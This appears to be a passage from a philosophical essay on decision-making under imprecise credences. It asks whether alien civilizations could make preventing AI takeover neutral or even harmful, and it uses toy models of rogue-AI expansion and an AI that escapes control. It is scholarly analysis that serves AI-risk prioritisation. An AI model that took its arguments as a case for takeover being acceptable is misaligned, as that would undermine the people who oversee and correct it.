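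*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* raises a better objection, which is that no sharp line separates plausible distributions from implausible ones. The verdict often depends on the most extreme distributions, and their place in the set is the most arbitrary. In the less hopeful case with f as high as 0.9, D is positive throughout if the range for v_A stops at 0.36, but its sign is indeterminate if the range extends to 0.37. Nobody could defend a boundary that precise. The objection has less force when negative results take up a large part of the range, as they do if the range for v_A extends to 0.6.

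### The same ignorance as a single number

Riché avoids these problems by using best guesses throughout. He multiplies his 84% estimate of the alien share by his cautious 90% estimate of how well aliens use resources compared with a civilization from Earth, and rounds the result to 0.75. On these estimates, aliens would replace three quarters of the value lost if nothing from Earth expanded.

He applies this figure to four idealized kinds of work in his optimistic and pessimistic scenarios, in which humans align their AI half the time and 1% of the time. He assumes that a given effort shifts the log-odds of any outcome by the same amount, so that probabilities near 0 or 1 are harder to move. His results, as percentages of the most valuable kind of work in each column, are:

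| What the work makes more likely | Optimistic, aliens recover nothing | Optimistic, aliens recover 75% | Pessimistic, aliens recover nothing | Pessimistic, aliens recover 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something from Earth expands (as by preventing nuclear war or pandemics) | 56% | 14% | 26% | 6% |
| A misaligned AI stays at home | 0% | 56% | 0% | 19% |
| Whatever expands is aligned | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
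| Something expands and it is aligned (effort split equally) | 78% | 57% | 63% | 53% |

Aliens reduce the value of preventing extinction by about three quarters, but they do not reduce the value of ensuring that whatever expands is aligned. They also make it worthwhile to stop a misaligned AI from expanding. Stopping it would be pointless if the region then stayed empty.

Riché speculates that some safety work could do harm. Work that only stops an early AI from destroying humanity, when that AI is too weak to settle space, does not make humanity better at alignment. A later, stronger AI might then escape and take the region from aliens. He thinks this is fairly unlikely to reverse the sign of the value of any existing line of work.

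In the toy model, the sign reverses only if humans are markedly worse at alignment than aliens are. In his optimistic scenario, the alien inheritance f v_A is about 0.5. If humanity survives the early AI and then has a probability *a* of aligning later ones, its survival is worth *a* + (1 − *a*) × 0.25, because a misaligned AI would leave the region to aliens half the time. That is more than 0.5 only if *a* is above one third. In his pessimistic scenario, aliens fail at alignment as often as humans do, so their inheritance is worth almost nothing and saving humanity is still slightly better.

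Replacing Riché's numbers with ranges changes one of his conclusions but not the other. Suppose f is between 0 and 0.9, and aliens do between 0.25 and 2 times as well as the average civilization from Earth, which is Riché's own 80% interval. In the optimistic scenario, the alien inheritance is then between 0 and 1.2. The value of making expansion from Earth more likely ranges from −0.53 to +0.67, so the sign of preventing extinction is indeterminate. D stays positive, between 0.4 and 1. With f at 0.84, D would turn negative only if aliens did about 3.6 times as well as the average civilization from Earth.

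### DiGiovanni's case study

DiGiovanni uses ranges for every parameter. He asks whether working on a particular line of AI safety research is better than not doing so, and divides the long-run future into four outcomes. In the first three, a civilization from Earth permanently fixes its values and then settles space. Those values are a rogue AI's in the first outcome, relatively benevolent humans' in the second, and relatively malevolent humans' in the third. The fourth, "other", covers everything else, including aliens settling space because nobody from Earth does.

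| Outcome | Change in its probability (percentage points) | Value if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −2 to +1 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent humans | −0.5 to +1 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent humans | whatever makes the changes sum to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Other | −2.1 to +2.6 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

To get the net effect of the research, he multiplies each change in probability by the value of the outcome and adds up the four products. He calls his inputs "wild guesses" and says that he pulled the exact numbers "out of thin air". He then works out three pairs of examples, changing as little as possible within each pair:

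| What changes within the pair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a future under benevolent humans falls from 2 to 0.2 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| Research raises the chance of the rogue AI outcome by half a point instead of lowering it by half a point | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
| Most of the probability that would have gone to benevolent humans goes to "other" | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

All six combinations lie within his ranges, and some results are positive and others negative, so the research is neither better nor worse than doing nothing under maximality.

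In *Cluelessness*, a 2026 summary that shares its title with Greaves's paper, DiGiovanni restates the argument without the formal rule. To prefer one act for its total consequences, we need grounds to expect that an idealized version of ourselves who could add up all those consequences would rate it higher. We have no such grounds if our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, and he thinks it is too coarse for any two acts.

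### Where the aliens come in

The case study combines two kinds of doubt, which DiGiovanni distinguishes with a framework he credits to Anni Leskelä. An intervention lacks "outcome robustness" if it is unclear whether its intended result would be good. It lacks "implementation robustness" if it is unclear whether it would achieve that result without doing worse damage elsewhere. For example, safety research might make AI companies complacent, or affect a race between countries in a way that leads to war. Someone could be certain that preventing a takeover is good and still have this second doubt about every project she could fund.

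Aliens mostly affect the first kind of doubt. The formula for D isolates this doubt by assuming that a person lowers the probability of takeover and changes nothing else. In DiGiovanni's terms, the simplest such project would move one percentage point of probability from the rogue AI to benevolent humans. On his ranges, that is worth between −0.008 and +0.02. The value of "other" futures doesn't affect this result, because their probability hasn't changed. Aliens could matter here only through encounters, which he mentions among the reasons human settlement might not be better than AI settlement.

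The alien inheritance matters when a project also changes the chance that nobody from Earth expands. DiGiovanni doesn't vary the value of "other" futures on its own, but his figures allow it. The example worth +0.0005 assumes that the research makes the rogue AI outcome half a percentage point less likely and "other" a full percentage point less likely, and that "other" futures are worth 0.5. If only the value of "other" changes, the net effect is 0.0055 minus 0.01 times that value. The effect turns negative when the value passes 0.55, well inside his range of −0.2 to 1.5. As the value rises across that range, the net effect falls from +0.0075 to −0.0095.

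This looks like a very low threshold for aliens. Benevolent humans are worth 0.6 in this example, so if "other" meant only that aliens inherited the region, aliens who claimed 90% of it would need to do only 2% better than humans, compared with 80% better in the toy model. The threshold is lower because the research in this example prevents "other" futures more than it prevents takeovers, which makes the comparison similar to the one between human survival and extinction, where good aliens have always mattered a lot. "Other" also covers much more than alien inheritance. It includes futures in which life on Earth dies out and intelligence evolves again, or in which people settle space before fixing their values, so its value could be high for reasons unrelated to aliens.

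In another of his examples, good aliens strengthen the case for the research. He gets −0.0122 by assuming that the research makes "other" futures 0.9 percentage points more likely and that these futures are worth nothing. If they were worth more than about 1.36, the result would be positive. As with the gap between s_H and s_T, the effect of good aliens depends on whether the intervention leaves them more room or less.

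### Which combinations are credible together

DiGiovanni assumes for simplicity that the values of the four outcomes are independent. This lets him pair any value in one range with any value in another, as he does when he pairs benevolent humans worth 0.2 with a rogue AI worth 0.7. But some of the uncertainty about these values is shared. For instance, if digital minds can't be conscious, a future full of them loses much of its value whoever built it.

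Suppose all the uncertainty were of this kind, and a rogue AI would always produce half as much value as benevolent humans. The human outcome could still be worth anything from 0.2 to 2, and the AI outcome anything from 0.1 to 1, nearly the same as DiGiovanni's ranges. But shifting one percentage point of probability from the AI outcome to the human one would always increase expected value, by between 0.001 and 0.01. So overlapping ranges do not by themselves make the sign indeterminate.

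The sign of D also depends on whether v_H and v_evolved can vary independently. Suppose each ranges from 0.2 to 1, f = 0.9, evolved aliens control half of alien-held resources, and the other inputs are as in the less hopeful case. If any combination is allowed, D can be as low as −0.068, which happens when v_H is 0.2 and v_evolved is 1. If v_evolved can be at most twice v_H, D is never below 0.04.

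A correlation also needs evidence, and the evidence here is incomplete. Humans and aliens both evolved and face the same facts about consciousness, but some doubts concern only humans. DiGiovanni asks whether our species might be unusually stubborn about philosophy, which would lower v_H but not v_evolved or v_T. He would also say that considerations nobody has thought of could break the correlation. They could, but anyone who rejects the limit of two has to explain why her evidence permits a distribution on which aliens do, say, three times as well as humans *on average*, rather than just in some possible world.

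Ignorance does not always produce a wide range. Mogensen describes a counterexample by the philosopher James Joyce, in which someone draws a coin of unknown bias from an urn where every coin biased towards heads is matched by one equally biased towards tails. The coin's chance of landing heads could be almost anything, but a rational person's credence that it will land heads is exactly one half, because she knows that the biases in the urn are symmetric.

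DiGiovanni responds to the charge that his ranges are arbitrary by arguing that a single number would be more arbitrary. That may or may not justify refusing to give a best guess, but it doesn't justify any particular width, and the width can determine whether the sign is indeterminate. In the example worth +0.0005, the result is positive throughout a range of −0.2 to 0.5 for "other" futures, but not throughout a range of −0.2 to 1.5. He does have general reasons to prefer wide ranges. Any list of outcomes short enough to evaluate is coarse, and we tend to discover considerations that happen to interest us, so the ones we know about may be unrepresentative. These are good reasons to distrust a narrow range, but they don't establish whether this one should extend to 1.5.

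### Do reasonable credal sets all favour reducing AI risk?

Greaves and MacAskill think that no plausible amount of imprecision would undermine their case for work on AI risk. They deny that any reasonable credal set contains a probability function on which this work saves only 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than the 0.025 they estimate for malaria nets. To get a figure that low, one would have to expect 10¹⁴ future people, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.001%, and think that a billion dollars of careful spending would reduce that chance by 0.001% of its size. They concede that the case for excluding such a function from a credal set is less clear than the case against having it as one's only credence function.

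DiGiovanni replies that they greatly understate how far such work could backfire. Their example multiplies the number of future people, the chance of catastrophe and the proportion averted. None of these can be negative if the last is a reduction, so the product can only show how large a benefit is. If D is negative, the same enormous numbers imply an enormous harm. Elsewhere in the paper, they argue that it is too pessimistic to think safety work no more likely to succeed than to backfire. That helps with the doubt about implementation, but not with the doubt about outcomes, because they assume an AI catastrophe would be at least as bad as extinction, and the alien argument disputes how bad either would be.

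### Constraints that would make the sign positive again

To escape the argument, a person needs constraints that rule out every distribution on which D is negative, but she does not need exact values for the alien parameters. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think other settlers would probably do worse than humans. That would be enough if it held under every distribution in her set, provided that human expansion is good, humans are more likely than the AI to expand, and encounters don't favour the AI. But they offer it as an overall expectation, which is compatible with other settlers doing better than humans under some distributions.

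A weaker constraint would do. If human expansion would be good, she can let aliens outperform humans so long as she limits by how much, and so long as humans don't lose too much in encounters. The two limits draw on the same margin. With f = 0.9, s_H = 0.9, s_T = 0.5, v_T = 0.1 and no encounter effects for the AI, D stays positive if humans' expected loss from encounters is below these amounts:

| Value aliens produce per unit, relative to humans | If v_H = 1 | If v_H = 0.2 |
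|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.54 | 0.064 |
| 1.5 times | 0.34 | 0.024 |
| 2 times | 0.14 | D is negative even with no loss |

Someone who thinks human control would go well can therefore remain uncertain about much of the alien parameters. Even if aliens claim nearly everything we leave and use it one and a half times as well as we would, D is still positive if the expected loss to threats and wars is less than a third of what humans would produce. A smaller f, or an AI more likely to expand, would relax the limits further.

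At v_H = 0.2, the limits are much harder to defend. Even if aliens only matched humans, an expected loss of 0.064 would be enough to reverse the sign. A threat that would destroy 1.5 units of value would cause that expected loss if it had about a 4% chance of being carried out, and nobody has evidence that could exclude such a chance. Narrowing f would not help much, because even with no alien inheritance, the limit rises only to 0.144, or a chance of just under 10%. She would do better to look for evidence that humans in control would use resources far better than a takeover AI would.

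## Whether the credences should be narrowed to a best guess

A person who settles on one number for each alien parameter gets one value for D and doesn't need maximality. On most such guesses, preventing a takeover is better than not preventing it. Riché's figures gave D = 0.75 in his optimistic scenario. In the less optimistic case (v_H = 0.2, v_T = 0.1, s_H = 0.9, s_T = 0.5), letting f range from 0 to 0.9 and v_A from −0.2 to 0.6 put D between −0.086 and +0.202, but the midpoints of those ranges give about +0.09. If she treats every combination as equally likely, the probability that D is negative is only about 7%, because aliens have to be both common and much better than humans to make it negative.

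### The case against picking a number

In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that she is often not justified in narrowing her credences to a single number. By a credence he means how plausible she finds something, which may differ from the odds at which she would bet or from what a perfect reasoner would believe in her place. If her evidence, the intuitions she has reason to trust and general principles of reasoning still leave several weightings open, picking one is arbitrary, and he thinks she should suspend judgment.

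The principle of indifference, seemingly the obvious way to assign a probability under ignorance, gives conflicting answers for quantities, as it does for the book of unknown colour. DiGiovanni borrows an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in which a factory makes cubes with side lengths between 0 and 1. Spreading credence evenly over the length gives a probability of 1/2 that a side is no longer than 1/2, but spreading it evenly over the area of a face gives 1/4.

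The alien share has the same problem. In Riché's simple model, with an average of *k* civilizations per reachable universe, at least one of them can reach a fraction 1 − e^(−*k*) of places. Suppose she treats that fraction as f, knows only that *k* lies within certain limits, and sets v_A at 0.4, twice what humans produce in the less hopeful case:

| What she spreads her credence evenly over | Limits on *k* | Average f | D |
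|---|---|---|---|
| The fraction of places reached | 0.01 to 100 | 0.5 | +0.05 |
| *k* itself | 0.01 to 100 | 0.99 | −0.03 |
| The order of magnitude of *k* | 0.01 to 100 | 0.56 | +0.04 |
| The order of magnitude of *k* | 10⁻²⁰ to 100 | 0.10 | +0.11 |

Spreading credence evenly over *k* is hard to defend, because it puts 99% of the probability above 1. Spreading it evenly over orders of magnitude suits a quantity whose size nobody knows, but then the average depends on how rare she allows civilizations to be. DiGiovanni mentions the possible remedy of applying the principle only to whichever variables explain all the others. For f, those would include the chemistry behind the origin of life, and nobody knows how to list the possibilities for that chemistry.

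Preferring simpler hypotheses doesn't help much either. Jesse Clifton, who wrote nearly all of the essay's appendix, asks whether a physics with more kinds of particle is simpler than one with more forces, and by how much. It is no easier to say whether "evolved minds end up with the same values" is simpler than "their values drift apart", because the first needs a mechanism that makes values converge and the second needs many different outcomes.

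If she keeps her ranges and takes the middle as her best guess, the result depends on which middle she takes. In the less hopeful case, the middle of D's range is +0.06, while calculating D from the middle values of f and v_A gives +0.09. If she lets v_A go as high as 1, the first method gives −0.01 and the second gives +0.06. DiGiovanni grants that she could name a figure if forced, but denies that this would make it her belief.

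### A digit of pi and a lucky guesser

A commenter on Buhler's dog-and-cat post defended the opposite view, agreeing that many human credences are imprecise but seeing this as unfinished thinking. The commenter argued that people stop narrowing a range when more thought isn't worth the effort, but can already estimate where it would lead.

The commenter's example was a bet that loses $1 if the 20th digit of pi is odd and wins $2 if it is even. Working out the digit would move the probability of "even" to either 0 or 1. Someone who hasn't worked it out can still expect a probability close to 50%, which makes the bet worth about $0.50, and it would be strange to say that this expected value gives them no reason to take the bet.

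DiGiovanni eventually agreed about the probability. He knows nothing that favours one digit over another, so indifference plausibly gives him 50%, and the case doesn't call for imprecision. In his revised case, Sally has an uncanny record of guessing whether distant digits of numbers like pi are odd or even. She is right 70% of the time overall, about 95% of the time when ecstatic, 50% when neutral and 10% when very sad. Nobody knows how she does it, and she has never tried a digit before the millionth. Today she has won a promotion and had an important flight cancelled, and she guesses that the 20th digit is odd.

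DiGiovanni thought a credence in "odd" of anywhere from 40% to 75% was defensible. At those credences the commenter's bet is worth between −$0.25 and +$0.80, so maximality permits her to take it or leave it. (The digit is 6, so Sally was wrong and the bet would have won.)

The commenter replied that a first glance might suggest 30% to 90%, more careful thought 40% to 75%, and longer thought perhaps 45% to 55% or 50% to 70%. If she reached 45% to 55%, the bet would be worth taking throughout the range, but at 50% to 70% it would still be indeterminate whether to take it. The commenter accepted that some imprecision might remain even after unlimited thought. But since people can't tell which of their own ranges would remain, the commenter didn't find the question very interesting. DiGiovanni thought it mattered a great deal, because people are choosing careers and causes now, with the ranges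 they have.

If Sally had only the principle of mediocrity to go on, she would set the expected v_evolved equal to v_H, and estimating the value of alien civilizations would be like guessing the digit of pi. But she also has to consider selection against compassion, Soares's doubts about alien consciousness, and the possibility that humans are unusually stubborn about philosophy. These considerations have no common scale, like the promotion and the cancelled flight, so the estimate is more like Sally's guess.

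Once she has chosen a rule for weighting possible worlds, the evidence can limit the alien share, f, quite well, at least if she counts her copies. Choosing the rule is harder, and she can't compute how much credence to give each rule as she could compute a digit of pi. Suppose f is 0.84 if she should count her copies and 0.01 if she shouldn't, and v_A is 0.6. In the less hopeful case, D then turns negative once her credence that she should count them passes about 64%.

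So the alien parameters mostly resemble Sally's guess, but that alone doesn't make the sign of D indeterminate. Her range of 40% to 75% makes the value of the bet indeterminate only because it includes the break-even point of 67%. If the bet had paid $4, she should have taken it at any credence in the range.

### Fragile credences

Lewis thinks the real difficulty is that credences about the far future are fragile, meaning that further thought would probably change them. A person can give a sharp best guess about a charity's long-term effects and add that she is deeply uncertain. Her mistake would be to act on a few minutes' thought when so much depends on the answer and more thought could improve it. If she had no more time, or if a thousand years of study would leave her view unchanged, she should act on her best guess. DiGiovanni disagrees about the second case, because he thinks suspending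 judgment can be right even when further study would not change the uncertainty.

Fragility is a useful guide to research here. Astronomers may learn whether planets around small stars can support life, which bears on f. In the less hopeful case, with v_A still anywhere between −0.2 and 0.6, learning that f is at most 0.5 would make D positive throughout, but learning that f is 0.84 would leave the sign of D open. DiGiovanni warns that research on the tractable questions is futile if the sign still depends on the intractable ones. Whether it does here depends on what astronomers find.

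Lewis also has a strong objection to credal sets, known as belief inertia. Suppose someone's credences that a coin will land heads cover everything between 0 and 1. They still cover that whole range after any number of flips, because for any run of results the set contains functions that those results barely change.

Something similar happens with aliens. Suppose the person whose probability for a crowded universe ranges from one in a million to one in ten finds evidence that is 100 times as likely in a crowded universe as in a sparse one. Her range now runs from one in ten thousand to 92%. By most measures she is less decided than before, even though she has learned a great deal. She could avoid this by starting with a narrower set of probabilities, but Lewis thinks it ad hoc to trim a set just so that it will respond to evidence.

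Lewis concedes that indeterminacy would be reasonable for someone who had no idea which members of her set were more plausible than others, but he thinks people nearly always have some idea. Someone who includes the one-in-a-million function probably finds it less plausible than some of the others, and a plain credal set can't represent that difference.

### Does a guess only have to beat chance?

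Lewis argues that someone whose guesses tend towards the truth at all will do better by guessing than by withholding judgment. His evidence is his own record in forecasting geopolitics. In December 2017, he put the chance that another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro by the end of 2018 at 10%, without looking into the politics of any of the 27 countries. None did. His Brier score, which measures squared error, was 0.02, whereas answering 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. He averages about 0.23 over all his forecasts, and the median forecaster on the same questions scores about 0.32. He thinks guesses about the long-term effects of an action differ from these forecasts in degree but not in kind.

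DiGiovanni accepts the record but doubts how far it extends. He quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out and saw no evidence that anyone can forecast geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the very obvious. Intuition can also mislead systematically, as in Tetlock's earlier work, where undergraduates did worse than random guessing. An intuition about aliens is some evidence, but nobody has ever scored one for accuracy, so we don't know whether such intuitions tend towards the truth or how far they should move our credences.

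A guess about which side is better can also be more reliable than chance and still give the wrong verdict. Suppose someone who judges that preventing a takeover is good has a 60% chance of being right. If prevention gains 0.1 when she is right and loses 0.2 when she is wrong, D is −0.02. Threats from aliens could produce this pattern, because they are unlikely to cause harm but would cause a lot if they did. Lewis's forecasts are better evidence than a tally of right and wrong answers, since the Brier score rewards accurate probabilities. But they give no practice at estimating how much is at stake, which matters just as much for D.

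### Money pumps and better-informed selves

Economists often require preferences to be complete, which means that for any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent. Someone with imprecise credences breaks this rule, and critics say others can then use her as a money pump. Suppose she can't compare funding safety research with funding a nature reserve. She starts with a plan to fund the research and keep $100. She agrees to swap this for funding the reserve, since neither is better. For the same reason, she then agrees to swap the reserve for the research without the $100, which leaves her with her original plan but $100 poorer.

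DiGiovanni answers that she never had to make the swaps. Because the options are incomparable, she may accept each swap but doesn't have to, so she can remember what she gave up and refuse any trade that would leave her worse off than when she began. He is also sympathetic to a more radical view, on which rationality concerns only what a person believes and wants at a single moment, so losses from a sequence of choices don't show that she is irrational. The modest answer is enough. The money pump shows that someone with incomplete preferences needs a policy about sequences of choices, but not that she needs a single probability for anything.

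The commenter in Buhler's thread also mentioned the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, under which anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if maximizing expected value. But completeness is one of those axioms, so citing the theorem can't persuade someone who rejects completeness.

Another argument appeals to what she would conclude if she knew more. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, a reply to DiGiovanni, interprets his own standard as a claim about how a better-informed evaluator would judge. That evaluator would know how common aliens are and what they do, and D would have a definite sign for her. If a person should defer to her better-informed self, it may seem that she should have a definite preference too.

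However, she can know that her better-informed self has a preference without knowing which one. Deference gives clear advice when every self she might become would agree. If some would favour prevention and others would oppose it, she has to weight them, and she was unable to defend those weights. The commenter's estimate of where further thought would lead has the same problem. DiGiovanni replied that if this estimate is itself indeterminate, it gives her no particular reason to adopt a determinate credence now.

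### The 2026 replies

In *Announcing*, Tremlett and Aldred (June 2026) offered prizes for essays answering DiGiovanni's sequence, with DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Clifton as judges. They separated his claim that nobody should assign literal precise expected values to actions from his claim that nobody should always force a best-guess comparison. The second claim matters more, because plenty of people act on rough comparisons without calculating anything. In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni says he is relatively confused about this part of his argument and expects criticism of it to be productive.

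A reader of the announcement objected that feeling arbitrary is no reason to avoid doing something, especially when nobody has offered a less arbitrary alternative. DiGiovanni answered that someone who picks one precise credence over many others does so for no reason, and that "what else is there?" is a poor defence. The reader replied that every belief rests on something with no deeper justification, and that people don't treat this as a decisive objection elsewhere. DiGiovanni said he didn't yet understand that argument.

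One competition entrant defended best guesses by arguing that unawareness threatens every decision, even whether to eat a sandwich, since nobody can put a limit on dangers they have never thought of. The entrant concluded that if people can rely on experience for everyday decisions, they can also rely on it for the far future, though less. DiGiovanni had argued that success in forecasting geopolitics might not transfer to the far future. The entrant replied that the same doubt applies to transferring success from 2025 to 2027, and saw no principled place to draw a line.

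This is a good argument against a sharp line, but DiGiovanni doesn't need one. People understand fairly well what eating a sandwich does because they have eaten many, but nobody has watched a civilization settle a galaxy. Evidence can weaken gradually until it no longer narrows the range of credences enough to determine whether the value is positive or negative, just as Tetlock's experts got gradually worse the further ahead they forecast.

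The entrant also argued that people can have good reasons they can't state. Mathematicians, for example, often sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone proves it. But mathematicians learn whose hunches to trust when the proofs eventually come, and hunches about aliens aren't tested this way. DiGiovanni commented that the entry hadn't engaged with the intuition behind his examples, which is that giving a determinate answer seems arbitrary. The entrant had said plainly that the examples didn't make a determinate answer seem arbitrary to him, and neither had much more to say on that point.

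*Unawareness as a computational constraint* uses chess as its model. A naive player sees that a move wins a pawn, but a better player sees that the knight is pinned, which makes the move a blunder. Chess engines estimate how many such surprises remain to decide when to stop searching and play. The essay infers that once sign-reversing considerations turn up rarely enough, a person can be confident in her best guess, at least by the standards of her own model. For aliens, nobody has measured how often such considerations turn up, and there are no known outcomes, like the results of finished chess games, to check an estimate against.

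It is also unclear what ignoring the problem would mean in practice. The essay *a case for ignoring unawareness 1* defends ignoring it on pragmatic grounds, but notes the objection that this could mean either buying malaria nets or taking account of as many strange considerations as possible. The difference is large when those considerations include aliens, because on Riché's figures keeping a misaligned AI at home is worth a great deal if aliens would use the space it left, and nothing if they wouldn't.

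### What each side must accept about aliens

Someone who acts on a best guess has to estimate, with very little evidence, a credence in counting copies, an average for how well aliens do compared with humans, and the probability that aliens would carry out a threat. In the less hopeful case, the sign of the value of preventing AI takeover can depend on whether she chooses 60% or 70% for the first, or 3% or 10% for the last. She has to act on her figures while admitting that another careful person might have chosen differently and reached the opposite verdict.

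Someone who keeps her ranges has to defend their extremes. Without encounter effects, she must say her evidence permits a distribution on which aliens produce, on average, at least 1.8 times as much value as humans in the less hopeful case, even if they claim 90% of what we leave. Pure ignorance about which species does better won't support that, because it would put the average for evolved aliens level with humans. She needs particular reasons to think aliens might do better that are strong enough to outweigh the likelihood that some aliens lose control of their own AI. She must also accept that strong evidence could leave her as undecided as before.

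If human control would go well and encounters with aliens don't go badly, D stays positive even if aliens are common and do considerably better than humans, so it makes no difference whether she uses a range of credences or a number within it. The choice matters when human control would be only slightly better than AI control. The best guess is then positive but small, at about 0.09, and even a slim chance that aliens carry out a threat against humans could eliminate it.

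## Whether the unknown alien effects cancel out

Someone who distrusts best guesses about aliens may still think she can ignore aliens. She doesn't know whether they would do better or worse than humans, so she reasons that the chance of better offsets the chance of worse, leaving only the known benefits of preventing a takeover. *The Cluelessness Objection*, a chapter of the online textbook Utilitarianism.net, argues similarly that saving a child's life has an expected value of one life saved, even though we don't know the long-term effects.

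To make the reply exact, split the advantage of preventing a takeover into a part without aliens, D₀, and an alien part, D_A:

**D = D₀ + D_A, where D₀ = s_H v_H − s_T v_T and D_A = s_H e_H − s_T e_T − (s_H − s_T) f v_A**

The reply is that D_A has an expected value of zero, so only D₀ remains. With s_H = 0.9, s_T = 0.5 and v_T = 0.1, D₀ is 0.13 if v_H is 0.2 (the less hopeful case) and 0.85 if v_H is 1.

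### Three meanings of cancelling

If humans and a takeover AI are equally likely to expand, the term for the alien inheritance cancels out of D by arithmetic, whatever aliens are like. It cancels even if a person's opinions about aliens are vague.

Sometimes a person has evidence that two quantities are equal, as with Joyce's urn of matched pairs of biased coins. Riché's similarity hypothesis, that other civilizations would use resources about as well as ours, is the same kind of judgment but has much weaker support.

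The reply about aliens does something else, which is to turn ignorance into a probability. The person can't tell whether aliens would do better or worse, so she gives each possibility 50%. Even then, D_A may not be zero. In the less hopeful case, with f = 0.9 and no encounter effects, the result depends on what she splits:

| The two equally likely possibilities | Average v_A | D_A | D |
|---|---|---|---|
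| Aliens do good, or an equal amount of harm | 0 | 0 | +0.13 |
| Aliens do better than humans, or worse by the same amount | 0.2 | −0.072 | +0.058 |
| Aliens do better than humans by 0.6, or worse by 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.144 | −0.014 |

People usually have the second row in mind, where aliens match humans on average. These aliens still remove more than half of the advantage of preventing a takeover, because a takeover would more often leave the region to them. In the third row, aliens are as likely to do worse than humans as to do better, but D is negative because the amount by which they might do worse isn't the same as the amount by which they might do better.

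### When a 50:50 split is reasonable

Greaves defends some reasoning of this kind in *Cluelessness*. If all you know about a coin is that it has a heads side and a tails side, any credence in heads other than one half seems arbitrary. Medicine also relies on such reasoning. To work out from a trial how likely a drug is to help, statisticians need a starting probability, and they usually choose one that favours no answer. Someone who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for following her doctor's advice.

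The split is most secure when every possible story has an opposite that we have no more reason to doubt, like the two stories about the old lady and the dictator. Some alien effects come in such pairs. Funding a safety researcher changes who meets whom, which many generations later may change the day a probe leaves and which aliens it meets first. Not funding the researcher could also have any of those effects, so the person in the example can ignore them.

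The considerations that matter most for D have no such partners, as we can see by trying to construct them:

- Aliens might threaten humans with suffering because humans care about it. In the mirror image, they threaten a squiggle-making AI with suffering because it cares, which we have no reason to expect.
- Some aliens may lose control of their AI, which then uses their territory badly. In the mirror image, the runaway AI uses it better than they would have. This could happen, but the reasons for expecting it are different and seem weaker.
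- Competition for space may favour settlers who don't mind causing suffering. Someone could argue that it favours compassionate settlers because they cooperate better, but that is a separate theory with its own evidence.

So the alien considerations belong to Greaves's complex case, and look symmetrical only when described very vaguely.

### What MacAskill and Soares claimed

In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni cites MacAskill and Soares as sources of the reply that the unknown effects cancel out, but the statements he quotes are narrower than the claim about aliens.

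Any action changes who gets born over the coming thousands of years. MacAskill said that the chance of doing harm this way cancels against the chance of doing more good than expected, so that "you end up going back to looking at the things you actually can estimate". Greaves would agree, because these effects come in matched pairs of possible harms and benefits. MacAskill's remark doesn't extend to considerations that differ in kind.

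Soares discussed how "black swans", important events that nobody had on their list of possibilities, should affect a forecast such as whether there will be a cure for Alzheimer's disease in 70 years. He would first ask which way the average surprise was likely to push the forecast, and would adjust it if he had a view. If he had no reason to expect a push in either direction, he would leave the forecast alone but expect large changes to it later.

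Soares gives odds on whether aliens are conscious and whether they keep control of their AI, and he doesn't assume that these considerations cancel out. At most, his argument supports assuming that the considerations nobody has thought of yet cancel out.

### Whether a discovery breaks the symmetry

DiGiovanni rejects even that. He argues that learning of a new consideration should change what we think about the ones we haven't discovered, and that those are then unlikely to remain exactly balanced.

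Suppose the person in the example assumes that all undiscovered considerations about aliens cancel out, and then reads Buhler's argument that competition selects against compassion. She might conclude that further considerations will also be bad news. Or she might conclude that, because Buhler was looking for reasons to worry about suffering, he and people like him probably overlooked encouraging considerations. These two inferences are very unlikely to be equally strong.

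Robi Rahman replied in the comments that this was great news, because if we know which way our estimates are biased, we can correct them and act on the result. DiGiovanni answered that the information suggests corrections in several directions at once. If we don't know what the overall correction should be, we can't conclude that none is needed.

In the urn example, the first flip will move a person's credence in heads away from one half, but this is no objection to starting there. If the coin lands heads, she should think heads more likely next time, because she has probably drawn a coin biased towards heads. She may not know by how much, but she knows the direction, so Rahman's advice works here.

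The same reasoning would apply to aliens if people came across considerations at random. But people tend to find the considerations they are looking for, so a discouraging discovery may be evidence about aliens or only about the people searching. DiGiovanni's answer therefore succeeds, but mainly because the search is biased. It wouldn't be enough that discoveries upset a balance.

### Whether this answer proves too much

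This answer, like unawareness in general, may seem to threaten every decision, since people choosing a job haven't thought of everything either. DiGiovanni replies that a comparison becomes indeterminate only when it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in a coarse picture, which everyday comparisons mostly don't. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, an essay from the 2026 competition, objects that the line between these two kinds of comparison is unclear, and it rejects the most radical version of his claim because of certain contrived choices. DiGiovanni told another reader that we are probably clueless at present about how any two actions compare when judged impartially, though he thought much more evidence and better theories could change this for some pairs.

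Whether alien effects could reverse the case for preventing takeover depends on the size of D_A relative to D₀. Breaking the symmetry shows that D_A isn't exactly zero, but doesn't show that it is large. With f between 0 and 0.9, v_A between −0.2 and 0.6 and no encounter effects, D_A lies between −0.216 and +0.072. That is enough to reverse a D₀ of 0.13 but far too little to reverse one of 0.85. Someone who thinks humans would use the future well can therefore accept everything DiGiovanni says about symmetry and still find that prevention is better, unless encounters or undiscovered considerations greatly widen the range.

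The same reasoning explains why people can justify ordinary choices without knowing everything that bears on them. When a person chooses a job for her own sake, the considerations she has missed probably don't cancel out exactly, but what she knows about the pay, the work and the commute usually outweighs their net effect.

### The small-improvement test

The sweetened bet suggests a test of whether someone regards two options as equally good. Hare's *Take the sugar* describes the general pattern, in which a person has no preference between A and B and still has none after a slight improvement to either one.

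Two projects could have identical known benefits and differ only in their alien effects, by a millionth of D_A. If the alien effects cancel exactly, the projects are equally good. One extra life saved by either project should then make that project the better one.

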